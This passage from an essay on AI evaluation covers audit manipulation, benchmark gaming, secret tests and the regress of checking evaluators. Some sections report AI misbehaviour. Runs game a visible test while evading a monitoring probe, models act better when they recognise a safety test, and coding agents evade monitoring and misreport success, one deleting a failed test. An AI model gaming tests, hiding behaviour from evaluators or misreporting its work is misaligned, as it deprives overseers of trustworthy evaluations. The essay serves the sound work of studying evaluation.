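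By the probe's score, 119 of the 266 runs looked clean. In 75 of these, the pass rate on the visible test was more than 10 percentage points higher than the pass rate on all the tests. Applying the same probe to the original, untrained copy of each model exposed some of them and left 67 runs that looked clean on both checks. Of those, 19 (28 per cent) had a gap of more than 30 points, compared with 34 per cent of all 266 runs, so passing both checks was surprisingly weak evidence that a run was well-behaved. Part of the reason is that Hochberg's cut-off for a clean score, which was only illustrative, excluded many well-behaved runs.

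The same data also count against a simple reading of the theory. Gaps above 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, but in only 13 of 90 with the largest penalty. Overall, runs with penalties showed less of this behaviour, although a clean score was poor evidence about any particular run. Hochberg accepts that the data do not show that penalties increased concealment, and that nobody has tested whether his formulas apply to training real language models.

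### Why clever questions may not help an auditor

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a model is sufficiently flexible, an auditor cannot choose questions that rule out the possibility that it behaves differently under audit.

They consider a company whose model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The auditor wants to know the difference in approval rates between two groups, say men and women. The auditor can ask about any applicants, choosing each question based on earlier answers, but can't see inside the model. Afterwards the company may replace the model, as long as the new one gives the same answers for the applicants the auditor asked about, since the auditor could ask again.

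So the company does not lie during the audit, but the replacement model in effect behaves well on exactly the cases the auditor tried, much as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

The theorem concerns how far apart the group differences of two models can be if both match all the answers the auditor received. If the company can use any function at all from applicants to decisions, this range is exactly

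2 − (the share of group 1 audited + the share of group 2 audited).

Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, and the auditor checks 500 of each and finds half approved in both groups. The company could then approve all the other men and none of the other women, giving men an approval rate of 95 per cent and women 5, a difference of 90 points. It could also do the reverse. The possible differences therefore span 180 points, out of a maximum of 200, so checking a tenth of the applicants has reduced the range open to manipulation by only a tenth.

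The formula depends only on how many people the auditor checks in each group, not on which ones. An auditor who picks them at random does exactly as well as one who picks them cleverly, because a completely flexible model's decision on one applicant gives no information about its decision on any other. Random sampling estimates the current model's behaviour well, to within a few points in this example, but gives almost no protection against a later switch.

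Few real models can represent every possible function, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to models that can fit any answers on a limited number of cases while remaining accurate elsewhere. For these models, they prove only a lower limit on the room for manipulation. They conclude that no sampling method can beat random sampling here too, but the lower limit alone doesn't establish this, because random sampling might leave more room than that minimum.

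Their experiments support the idea that more flexible models are harder to audit. After random audits of a tenth of the data, simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, while the most flexible models left almost the maximum on two of the three datasets. An auditor who knows that a company uses a simple type of model can therefore learn more from each answer. These results cover yes-or-no decisions about tables of data. Language models are far more flexible, so the problem looks worse for them, but the theorem doesn't cover free text.

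*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), later work by several of the same researchers, considers a company that does change its answers for the auditor. If the auditor privately knows the right answers in some cases, a company that changes its decisions to look fair will get those cases wrong, which limits how much unfairness it can hide. The knowledge has to be private because a company with the same dataset can tailor its answers to it.

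### What inside access adds

Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions. An auditor who keeps a copy of the tested model, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it, can check whether the company has switched models. But this wouldn't have caught Volkswagen, which sold the same cars it had tested, and it won't catch a model that can itself recognise an audit.

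Auditors can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by intervening inside the model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the evaluation company Apollo Research, describes such an experiment from the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during safety training, including some associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them while the model took a safety test. The model mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn says this is what one would expect if recognising the test had been causing some of the good behaviour. Suppressing the patterns associated with suspicious content may instead have made the model less wary of bad requests in general, whether or not it thought it was being tested.

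Developers also have records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method in which researchers remove identifying details from real conversations and have a new model continue them. Because the conversations began with real users, they contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. Outsiders could try this with public collections of conversations, but OpenAI warns that older collections may miss problems that occur in current use.

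Sometimes users share their own records. The research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset and some from its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of sessions, and of misrepresenting success in about 2 per cent. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then claimed to have converted them all. Because these were real jobs, the results show how agents behave outside a test. However, researchers find such cases only after the agent has done the damage.

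## Do secret, random or renewed tests stop the gaming?

Secret, random or renewed tests stop some of the gaming. A developer can't memorise questions it has never seen, and it has less reason to train narrowly if it doesn't know what the next test will cover. But every use of a test reveals something about it, and hidden tests are harder for outsiders to check. New questions help in the long run only if the evaluator can find out what the old ones missed.

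### Why a published test narrows training

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the problem as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A set of tasks, F, matters to society, and each task has a weight, μ, for how much it matters. The evaluator knows about some of these tasks. The developer may know about others, perhaps from its own private tests, and some may be unknown to both.

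The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score the test tasks. The developer then builds the model it expects to score highest, and the evaluator runs the test. The evaluator wants a model that does well on all of F but can test it only on the tasks it has.

In this game, training for a task really does make the model better at it, so the harm comes from what the developer neglects rather than from cheating.

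Suppose four skills matter equally, and a model has a limited capacity to divide among them, so that the squares of its four skill levels add up to 1. (Truong and colleagues use the same kind of budget in their simulation.) The evaluator has tests for only two of the skills. What the developer does depends on what it thinks the test will cover:

| What the developer expects | Skill levels it chooses | Average over all four skills |
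|---|---|---|
| The two skills the evaluator has published | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 | 0.35 |
| Any of the four, equally likely | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any of three, equally likely | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0 | 0.43 |
| One particular skill | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

The specialised model in the first row scores 0.71 on the published test and the balanced one scores 0.50, so the leaderboard ranks the worse model first.

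Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, published test that leaves tasks out, a missing task could matter so much that the model that is best for the developer is not the best for society. This is a worst-case result, and the omission may do little harm if training for the published tasks also improves the missing ones.

### What a hidden random task changes

Now suppose the evaluator announces that it will draw one task at random from its collection but doesn't say what the collection contains. The developer does best by building the model with the highest average score, weighting each task by how likely the developer thinks it is to be drawn. If the developer considers all four skills equally likely to be tested, it builds the balanced model.

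The evaluator still has tests for only two skills. The developer works on the other two as well because it wrongly believes they might be tested, so this kind of secrecy works best on a developer that overestimates what the evaluator can test.

Truong and colleagues show that the developer's model falls short of the best possible one for society by at most 4B·TV. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. TV is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and the true weights μ, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they have nothing in common. A developer whose beliefs match μ therefore builds the best model for society.

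Secrecy can backfire when a developer has other beliefs. In the last row of the table, a developer convinced that the hidden test covers one particular skill builds a worse model than it would have built for the published test. The evaluator may not find out that this has happened because, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge, it is not always possible to measure what developers believe.

### How the secret leaks

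One random task gives a very noisy score. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of k tasks is typically off by 0.3/√k. The error is 0.3 for one task, 0.15 for four and 0.03 for a hundred, so an evaluator who wants a stable leaderboard needs many tasks per round. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what this evaluator tends to ask.

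Suppose the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and then sees k tasks in each of t rounds. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most

4B·kt / (kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in F. With 400 tasks and four revealed per round, this limit is 0.36B after ten rounds and reaches B after about 33. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so from then on the guarantee says nothing. On a weekly leaderboard, that takes less than eight months. (The proof is looser than it needs to be. A slightly tighter version has 2B in place of 4B, and then the guarantee lasts 100 rounds.)

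The formula gives the maximum harm. The actual harm could be lower, because a slow or distracted developer might learn much less from the tasks it sees.

### Correcting the test

The evaluator can respond by changing what it tests. In the model, the evaluator finds one neglected task per round, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a share ρ of the test's weight to that task and similar ones. With ρ at 0.1, about a third of the test's original bias remains after ten rounds. The developer's knowledge of the test also goes out of date. If the developer sees four tasks per round, it never knows more about the current test than it would from seeing about 40 of that test's tasks. Some loss remains because each correction covers only one neglected task and those similar to it.

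Truong and colleagues use this to estimate how many tasks to reveal per round. They add the noise, σ²/k, to the long-run limit on exploitation, k/(ρ|F| + k), and find that the sum is smallest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

For σ = 0.3, ρ = 0.1 and 400 tasks, k* is about 2. That would be a strange choice for a leaderboard, since a score based on two tasks would typically be off by 21 points. k* is this low because the formula counts noise as a squared error, here only 0.045, and gives it the same weight as lost performance. Anyone ranking similar models would need to weight noise far more heavily.

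Truong and colleagues call the formula a heuristic. In one simulation with much noisier scores, it gave 11.5 tasks when the best number was 34, though a wide range of values did almost as well. The formula is more useful for its general implication that an evaluator who corrects the test faster can safely reveal more of it.

The same paper tests the theory in a simulation built from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU multiple-choice test. The researchers took 48 AI models' answers to 13,542 questions, fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills, and drew a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that needed none of four "hidden" skills. When the evaluator published its test, the simulated developer neglected the hidden skills, no matter how many of those 90 tasks the test included. When the evaluator used a secret, randomly chosen task instead, a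 developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks produced a model close to the best possible one.

Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting slowly, and Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do this by default. They note that HELM, a large academic benchmark, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers produced hundreds a year.

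The simulation used real questions and real model answers, but it replaced the developer with a formula that always gave the developer's best response. It therefore shows that the theory is coherent when applied to realistic data, but not how an actual company would react to a hidden test.

### Removing the incentive without secrecy

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse a different game, in which several developers compete and nothing is secret. Suppose one company's model is slightly better than its rival's, and first place brings in customers. If neither drills its model on the benchmark, the rival can take first place with a little drilling. The first company then drills to win it back. This continues until one of them gives up. The other then cuts back because its extra drilling is wasted, which makes drilling worthwhile again for the one that gave up. Chen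 and colleagues prove that current benchmarks generally have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own plan.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test, the method that restored agreement between language-model rankings in the earlier experiments. Practice has diminishing returns, so a model that has already had a lot gains little from more. They prove that, under certain conditions, the game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody does any extra drilling and the models rank by their underlying ability. In a case study on one benchmark, after 3,000 steps of shared practice, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking.

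If evaluators can get permission to train the models, this looks like a better remedy than secrecy against drilling on known tasks, though the two could be used together. It doesn't address tasks the benchmark leaves out, which are the main concern of Truong and colleagues.

### Keeping the questions from the developer

An announcement for a discussion session at the machine learning conference ICLR argues that if a model has never seen a private benchmark, "contamination becomes impossible by design". That is true, but it is hard to test a commercial model without revealing the questions, because evaluators usually send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that this makes AI tests leakier than school exams, because human candidates remember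 only a little of what they saw. A developer may promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise, and the developer could break it by accident.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a technical solution that uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. After both sides check that fingerprint, the developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave then runs the test and releases only the results they agreed to share.

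In a pilot, the research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. An earlier trial of the idea, in 2024, used the old model GPT-2 and five rows of data.

The pilot still required a good deal of trust in Google, which supplied the model, the cloud computers and the service that verified the chip's signature. AVERI also accepted that it couldn't inspect some of the software, which was proprietary. Even a perfect version would depend on the chip maker and the cloud company not colluding. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle now is the human work of legal agreements and code review, since the encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent.

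An enclave protects the questions from copying, but it can't stop a developer from training on similar tasks or a model from detecting that it is being tested.

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a one-off exam that also hides the type of task. Developers would know the rules and time limits, but not whether the tasks involved, for example, reasoning or extracting facts. They would have to submit a final version of the model before the organisers revealed the tasks, so nobody could enter 27 variants and publish only the best result. The organisers would run every model in the same way, then publish the questions, scoring code and results.

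The organisers would publish a hash of the exam, a short code computed from its encrypted files, before seeing the entries. Any later change to the files would produce a different code, so the organisers could show that they hadn't altered the exam.

This is close to the hidden random task in Truong and colleagues' game. Temporary secrecy is a good compromise because outsiders can check everything afterwards. But each exam works only once, and writing good questions for the next one is expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, cost more than $120,000.

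### Replacing the questions

LiveBench (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) has about a thousand questions with definite answers, many taken from recent mathematics contests, news articles and scientific papers. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest, so a full replacement takes about six months. The newest sixth stays private for a month.

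Fresh questions do expose memorisation. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* repeats an informal finding from 2023 that GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 per cent on new questions written in the style of the mathematics test GSM8K.

But new questions of the same type don't stop a developer from training a model on that type. One LiveBench task is to correct typing errors in the abstract of a new scientific paper. No model can have memorised next month's abstracts, but a developer can generate a million training examples by adding errors to old ones. In Truong and colleagues' terms, changing the questions while testing the same mix of skills leaves the bias in place. LiveBench partly avoids this by also adding new kinds of task.

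A cheaper approach is to have a program or a language model rewrite the old questions. Sun and colleagues tested 20 methods, including swapping in synonyms, translating into Chinese, adding wrong options and generating new questions from old ones. They trained ten models on questions from five benchmarks that the models showed no sign of having seen, and compared their answers before and after training.

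One study assessed 20 methods of rewriting test questions on two properties. The first is fidelity, meaning that a model that hasn't been trained on the test gets the same questions right and wrong in both versions. The second is resistance, meaning that training on the old version doesn't change which of the new questions a model gets right. None of the methods was significantly more resistant than leaving the questions alone across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both properties. The two properties tend to conflict because a memorised answer is more likely to help when the new question is close enough to the old one to test the same thing. The models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, so the result may not hold exactly for the largest models.

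### Questions written to defeat the current model

Some benchmarks get harder as models improve. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a platform where people write questions that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model on the enlarged collection, and the process repeats. This cycle could seemingly continue indefinitely.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, prove that progress from renewing a benchmark can stall after three rounds. Suppose training leaves an error rate of up to ε, say 10 per cent, on whatever data the developers use. People find the first model's mistakes and add them to the data for the second, then add the second's mistakes to the data for the third. The three models then take a majority vote, which is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong. Because each new model has trained on its predecessors' mistakes, they rarely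 fail on the same questions, and the combined error falls to around ε², or about 1 per cent if we ignore constants.

After that, further rounds may not help. Once the data consist of ten equal batches, a new model can get an entire batch wrong and still be 90 per cent accurate, so it can meet its target while failing on examples that earlier models got right. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds there are.

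Wrong or disputed answer keys make the problem worse. No model can reliably match an answer that is essentially random, so models keep failing these questions, which accumulate in the collection. A more complex design that nests one three-round process inside another reduces the error to around ε³ but needs nine rounds of data collection.

The theorem shows only that progress can stall. In simulations with CIFAR-10 and a set of language problems, the error did level off above zero, even though a perfect score was possible. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports a real trial of 20 rounds with paid workers, who fooled the model less and less often as it improved. The researchers stopped at 20 because performance was beginning to level off, so such a benchmark may stay useful for well over three rounds.

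### What secrecy costs

Keeping a test secret prevents outsiders from correcting its errors. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers corrected errors in GSM8K, which is public. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of mistakes on the original version, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. If GSM8K had been secret, only its owners could have discovered this difference. *M-GATE* (2026), a new translation benchmark, keeps its test private, publishes only sample questions, and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce.

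Whoever keeps a test secret also gains power over its results. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also produces training data for AI developers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* warns that the training data of Scale's clients may resemble Scale's tests, which would give those clients an advantage even if nobody intended it.

The paper recommends keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The owner of the SAT, the American college admission test, does roughly this by keeping the current questions secret but publishing what the test is meant to measure, how it is built and how well scores predict college grades. NIST similarly tests any company's face recognition software on images that the company never sees.

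This is sensible, though the paper oddly counts the scoring rule as content. It does so because developers can exploit a known rule, as they did on Chatbot Arena. But outsiders who know neither the questions nor the scoring rule can check very little. It seems better to publish the rule and limit how much each score reveals, as the Ladder does.

### Who notices what the test leaves out?

The hopeful part of Truong and colleagues' theory depends on the correction step, in which the evaluator finds the gaps in its own test. Test scores can't reveal these gaps, because a model that neglects an untested skill gets the same score as one that doesn't. Truong and colleagues suggest looking for them through user reports of failures that the test didn't predict, and through regular reviews of which languages and kinds of reasoning it covers.

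They justify the correction step by assuming that users encounter every kind of task equally often and are more likely to complain the worse the model does. The evaluator then adds tests for whatever users complain about. Under these assumptions, users are most likely to report the largest gaps, and the test moves towards what matters.

Real complaints are less evenly spread than that. A user whose program crashes will probably report it, but a user whose program has a hidden security hole may not notice for years. An evaluator who relied on complaints would keep adding tests for crashes and none for security holes, and developers would train their models to pass those tests. Somebody has to look for the holes directly, for example by hiring people to attack the finished programs.

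## If every evaluator needs an evaluator, does the chain ever end?

The people who look for those holes will miss some of them, so a careful company might pay a second team to check the first. Who checks the second team? The regress of justification is the worry that this question has no last answer. It rests on three premises:

1. A verdict deserves trust only if somebody has evaluated its source and found it reliable.
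2. That evaluation is itself a verdict, and it comes from some source.
3. No source can certify itself, either directly or by certifying the source that certified it.

Suppose an AI judge marks medical advice. By the first premise, its marks deserve trust only if somebody, such as a panel of doctors, has evaluated the judge. By the second, the panel's finding is another verdict, so somebody has to evaluate the panel. By the third, the judge can't do it. Each new evaluator needs another, and since nobody can finish an endless series of evaluations, no verdict ever deserves trust.

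Almost nobody believes that conclusion. Larkin's university lecture notes, *The Infinite Regress Problem*, present the same puzzle about beliefs as a list of claims that are each plausible but cannot all be true, including the claim that some beliefs are justified. Anyone who thinks some evaluations are worth having must likewise give up one of the premises or explain how an endless chain could be acceptable.

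The argument is about whether people have good reason to rely on an evaluator's verdicts. It doesn't show that any particular verdict is wrong, just as a thermometer can be accurate even if no one has tested it.

Whoever watches an evaluator may also have reasons to misreport, and so needs watching. This regress of incentives is separate from the problem that evaluators can be honestly mistaken. An auditor with the expertise to judge correctly may still misreport to keep a client, and a fine might change that. A fine wouldn't help honest doctors who all learned from the same outdated textbook, because they don't know they are wrong.

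### Stopping, looping or going on forever

A chain of reasons can take three forms, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* matches each to a school of thought. Foundationalists think the chain stops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes foundationalism as the view that all justified belief rests ultimately on beliefs whose justification doesn't come from other beliefs. In the medical example, the chain might stop at the doctors, whom everyone accepts as competent. The usual objection is that nothing supports the stopping point.

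At least some coherentists allow the chain to loop back. The doctors might check the judge, and the judge's marks might then show which doctors had been careless. But two bad evaluators could also rate each other as reliable. Infinitists accept an endless chain, but no company could carry out endless evaluations.

An endless series is not always a fault in a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two examples. Every natural number has a successor that is also a natural number, and few people find this worrying. The claim that every event was caused by an earlier one is more troublesome, because physics gives good reason to think that past time is finite.

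The regress argument needs the claim that every evaluation must be evaluated before anyone can trust it. This is like the claim about causes, because each link depends on an earlier one. The weaker claim that every evaluation can be evaluated is like the claim about numbers, and means only that a further check is always available.

Whether the regress matters also depends on what people want to know. Adding evaluations won't help someone who trusts nothing, but a hospital that already trusts its doctors can learn a lot about a new AI judge from a single comparison with their judgments.

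### The experimenters' regress

Scientists face a similar problem when they use a new kind of instrument to look for something nobody has seen. The sociologist Harry Collins called this the experimenters' regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) describes the regress as circular, since a correct result is one that comes from a properly working apparatus, and a properly working apparatus is one that gives correct results.

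Collins's main example is the early search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. The physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them, but six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber's detector was responding to something else, or the other six weren't good enough. Deciding which seems to require already knowing whether there were waves to detect. Collins argues that the six experiments were not true replications of Weber's, and that methods and evidence alone could not settle the matter. In his account, physicists escape the regress by negotiating, and their careers and other interests influence the negotiation.

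Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, replies in the same encyclopedia entry that the physicists had good reasons. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and could detect them with their preferred method of analysis, but not with Weber's. They also tried his method on their own data, in case theirs was hiding the waves, and still found nothing. They exchanged data and programs to check one another's results. Weber admitted to a programming error that had created false matches between his two detectors, and he reported matches between recordings that were actually made four hours apart.

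Franklin seems right that this was more than a negotiation, although the physicists had no formal rule for how many errors should discredit an experiment. Collins still has a point that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if a real wave would look like it, and nobody had seen a real wave. The critics partly answered this objection by also searching for longer pulses. In the entry's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, Franklin adds that the case is "not at all typical of physics experiments".

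It may be more typical of AI safety. Suppose evaluators build a test for whether a model secretly pursues goals of its own, and every model passes. The models may be fine, or the test may not work. No one has a list of models known to have secret goals, but researchers can train a model to have one and see whether the test catches it. This check has the same strength as the artificial pulse, and the same weakness, because a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

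Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that calibration need not be circular, because it can use a signal other than the one the experiment is looking for. Boyd's example comes from a letter by the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle. After a servant found a neck of veal glowing in the larder, Boyle put a piece in his air pump to see how removing the air would affect the glow. The glow hardly faded, and he wondered whether the pump had been leaking, so he added a mercury gauge, sealed the glass again and repeated the trial. This time the glow faded as the gauge showed the air leaving, and it returned when he let the air back in. The gauge let Boyle check the pump without relying on the glow.

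However, he looked for a leak only after a result surprised him. Einstein and de Haas, measuring a magnetic property of the electron, stopped searching for errors when their value matched their theory. Later experimenters repeated the measurement many times and settled on a different value. Likewise, an AI developer that investigates only its disappointing scores will publish inflated ones, even if every correction it makes is right.

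### How programme evaluators dealt with the regress

Evaluators of schools and social programmes have discussed this problem for half a century. Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, recalls inventing the word "meta-evaluation" for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation that had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and couldn't compare them. According to Stufflebeam (2001), in *The Metaevaluation Imperative*, Scriven's first article on the subject, published in 1969, argued that evaluations should themselves be evaluated because inaccurate or biased reports could lead people to buy poor educational products, which would harm children.

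*Meta-Evaluation* (Stufflebeam, 1974) turned the idea into a detailed scheme. It defines meta-evaluation as describing an evaluation and judging it against a set of ideas about what good evaluation is, which it sets out as eleven criteria. Four concern technical quality, such as whether the findings are true and whether competent judges would agree on them. Six concern usefulness, such as whether the findings arrive in time. The last is whether the evaluation is worth its cost.

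The scheme also divides the work by purpose, step and object. Insiders usually check an evaluation while it is under way, to improve it, and outsiders usually judge it afterwards. Either group must decide what to ask, collect the information and apply it. They can do this for the evaluation's goals, design, conduct or results, which makes 24 combinations.

Stufflebeam admits that meta-evaluation "involves infinite regression" and calls the regression a fundamental part of meta-evaluation. He then assumes, without much argument, that one level of checking is enough "in most practical situations".

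In a 2009 article, Scriven accepts that meta-evaluators need meta-meta-evaluators but denies that the regress is infinite, partly because money runs out and partly because the evaluator and the meta-evaluator judge each other. He calls the series "quickly convergent". For a $100,000 programme, the evaluation might cost $10,000 and the meta-evaluation $1,000, and the meta-meta-evaluator might be paid with a good dinner.

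A shortage of money explains why the chain stops, but not why anyone should trust the last check. By Scriven's own figures, money isn't much of an obstacle. If the first evaluation costs $10,000 and each later one costs a tenth as much as the one before, an endless chain costs only about $11,111. But cheaper checks tend to catch fewer errors. Scriven says elsewhere in the article that a full meta-evaluation would involve checking or repeating the data collection, which people rarely do.

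Evaluators who judge each other form a loop, but it can be a useful one, since an evaluator who has to answer a critic may also correct the critic. This works best if the two think differently. Scriven's advice on choosing a meta-evaluator is better than his answer to the regress. He recommends a "smart enemy", or at least a tough rival, who will want to find faults and will probably start from different assumptions. He also passes on a warning from the evaluator Jane Davidson that anyone who checks an evaluation against a standard checklist is relying on the checklist.

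An evaluation from 1995 shows where such a chain can end. Stufflebeam and two colleagues examined how Teach for America, which trains graduates to teach in inner-city schools, assessed its trainees. Two assessors scored each trainee's portfolio separately, and a third settled any large disagreement. The outside team watched the assessors train and work, analysed how consistent their scores were, and compared the assessment system with 21 professional standards. They concluded that Teach for America had done a creditable job.

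The committee behind those standards defined a standard as a principle commonly agreed to by the people whose work it will be used to judge, so this chain ended in an agreement among professionals. That is a reasonable place to stop, although a whole profession can agree on a mistake. The committee also warned against applying the standards uncritically outside the United States and Canada.

### Do more checks help?

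Scriven's series of costs converges, but whether the errors converge matters more. In an illustration with invented numbers, an AI judge gives the wrong verdict in 20 per cent of cases, and each further check corrects 70 per cent of the remaining errors without introducing new ones. In the second version, 5 of the 20 percentage points are a shared blind spot, meaning errors that every checker misses for the same reason.

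| Checks after the judge | Errors left, no shared blind spot | Errors left, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 6% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 5% |

If the evaluators share no blind spot, the regress hardly matters in practice. Three checks reduce the errors to one case in 200, which isn't certainty but is good enough for many purposes. A buyer usually just needs the error to be small enough, whereas the regress argument treats trust in a verdict as all or nothing.

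With a blind spot, the error never falls below 5 per cent, however many ordinary checks are added. Even a weaker check does more good than another ordinary one if it is of a different kind. If two ordinary checks leave an error of 6.4 per cent, a third would reduce it to 5.4 per cent. A check that catches only half of all errors, but does so both inside and outside the blind spot, would reduce it to 3.2 per cent.

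The blind spot also can't be detected from the checkers' own records. In the second version, the judge starts with errors in 20 per cent of cases, and 5.4 per cent remain after three checks. The checks find errors in 10.5, then 3.2, then 0.9 per cent of cases, each about 30 per cent as many as the one before. That pattern suggests that the judge started with 15 per cent errors and only 0.4 per cent remain, and the records would be exactly the same if that were true.

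The illustration assumes that checkers never overturn a correct verdict. If each check wrongly overturns 1 per cent of correct verdicts, the error rate levels off at about 1.4 per cent even in the chain without a blind spot, because each new check then adds as many errors as it removes. The illustration also assumes that the 70 per cent catch rate is known. Measuring that rate would require planting known errors and counting how many the checkers find, and planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

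### Trust until there is a reason for doubt

One reply to the regress rejects its first premise. Perhaps a verdict deserves trust until there is a specific reason to doubt it, as people assume with clocks and road maps. A chain can then stop at the first source that nobody has a specific reason to doubt. New evidence can reopen the matter, which makes the stopping point less arbitrary.

Boyd describes physicists working in roughly this way, adopting some assumptions tentatively and revising them if results don't fit. The OPERA experiment, for instance, seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, which would have upset much of physics. The researchers eventually found a disconnected cable in their equipment and revised their interpretation.

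Physicists found that error because the result was so outlandish. If a loose cable had moved the result closer to what they expected, they might not have noticed. Trust by default works well for errors that eventually cause obvious trouble, but less well for hidden ones, like the security holes that users fail to report.

In AI evaluation, we often already have a specific reason to doubt an evaluator. Training a model against an AI judge tends to produce answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, so we may not be able to trust the judge on those answers even if we could trust it on ordinary ones. Campbell's reasoning about the census also implies that famous benchmarks deserve less benefit of the doubt than obscure ones.

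### Tests that support one another

Another reply is to accept loops, as long as they are large and varied. Psychologists have long needed something like this, because nobody can compare a test of reasoning with people's true reasoning scores. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking whether a test's scores relate to other measurements as theory predicts. They called the whole set of predicted relations a nomological network.

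In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that AI researchers should do the same before building a benchmark for something as broad as reasoning. The paper's example network comes from a leading theory of human abilities, in which reasoning is made up of narrow tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and has definite relations to other abilities. Researchers would write independent tests for each task, check that tests of the same task agree, and combine the results into a reasoning score.

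Researchers would then check, across many models, whether the benchmark score rises with scores for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind, and is unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If either check fails, the benchmark may be measuring something else.

Some studies suggest that language models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which doesn't fit the network. The fault could lie in either test, or in the assumption that abilities are related in models as they are in people, and no rule determines which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only recently begun to validate them carefully.

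This method suits AI in one respect, since it is easier to give dozens of tests to the same models than to the same people. Still, Freiesleben claims only that coherence provides "partial justification" for describing models in the language of human psychology.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from methods that work differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking, in which biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells through microscopes that work on quite different physical principles. It would be an enormous coincidence if such different instruments all produced the same false pattern, so the dots are probably real.

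AI benchmarks are seldom that different from one another. Two of them can agree simply because large models do better on both, or because some models have been trained on multiple-choice questions. Agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. Passing a check it could easily have failed, such as showing no relation to an ability it isn't supposed to measure, is better evidence.

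*The Benchmarking Epistemology* makes the question more specific. A score supports a conclusion only with certain assumptions, so researchers should list them and look for evidence about each. In the Fragile Families Challenge, for example, every model was poor at predicting events in young people's lives, and some researchers wondered whether such events are unpredictable. To conclude that, they would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too few families in the data or important facts that nobody had recorded.

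This doesn't end the regress, because the evidence about each assumption rests on further assumptions. But researchers know how to investigate whether the sample is too small, which is often not true of the question "who evaluates the evaluator?"

### How thermometers improved without a standard

Measuring instruments can become better than the standards people first used to check them. The best-known example is the thermometer, whose history the philosopher Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Boyd cites this book for the idea of tentative assumptions.

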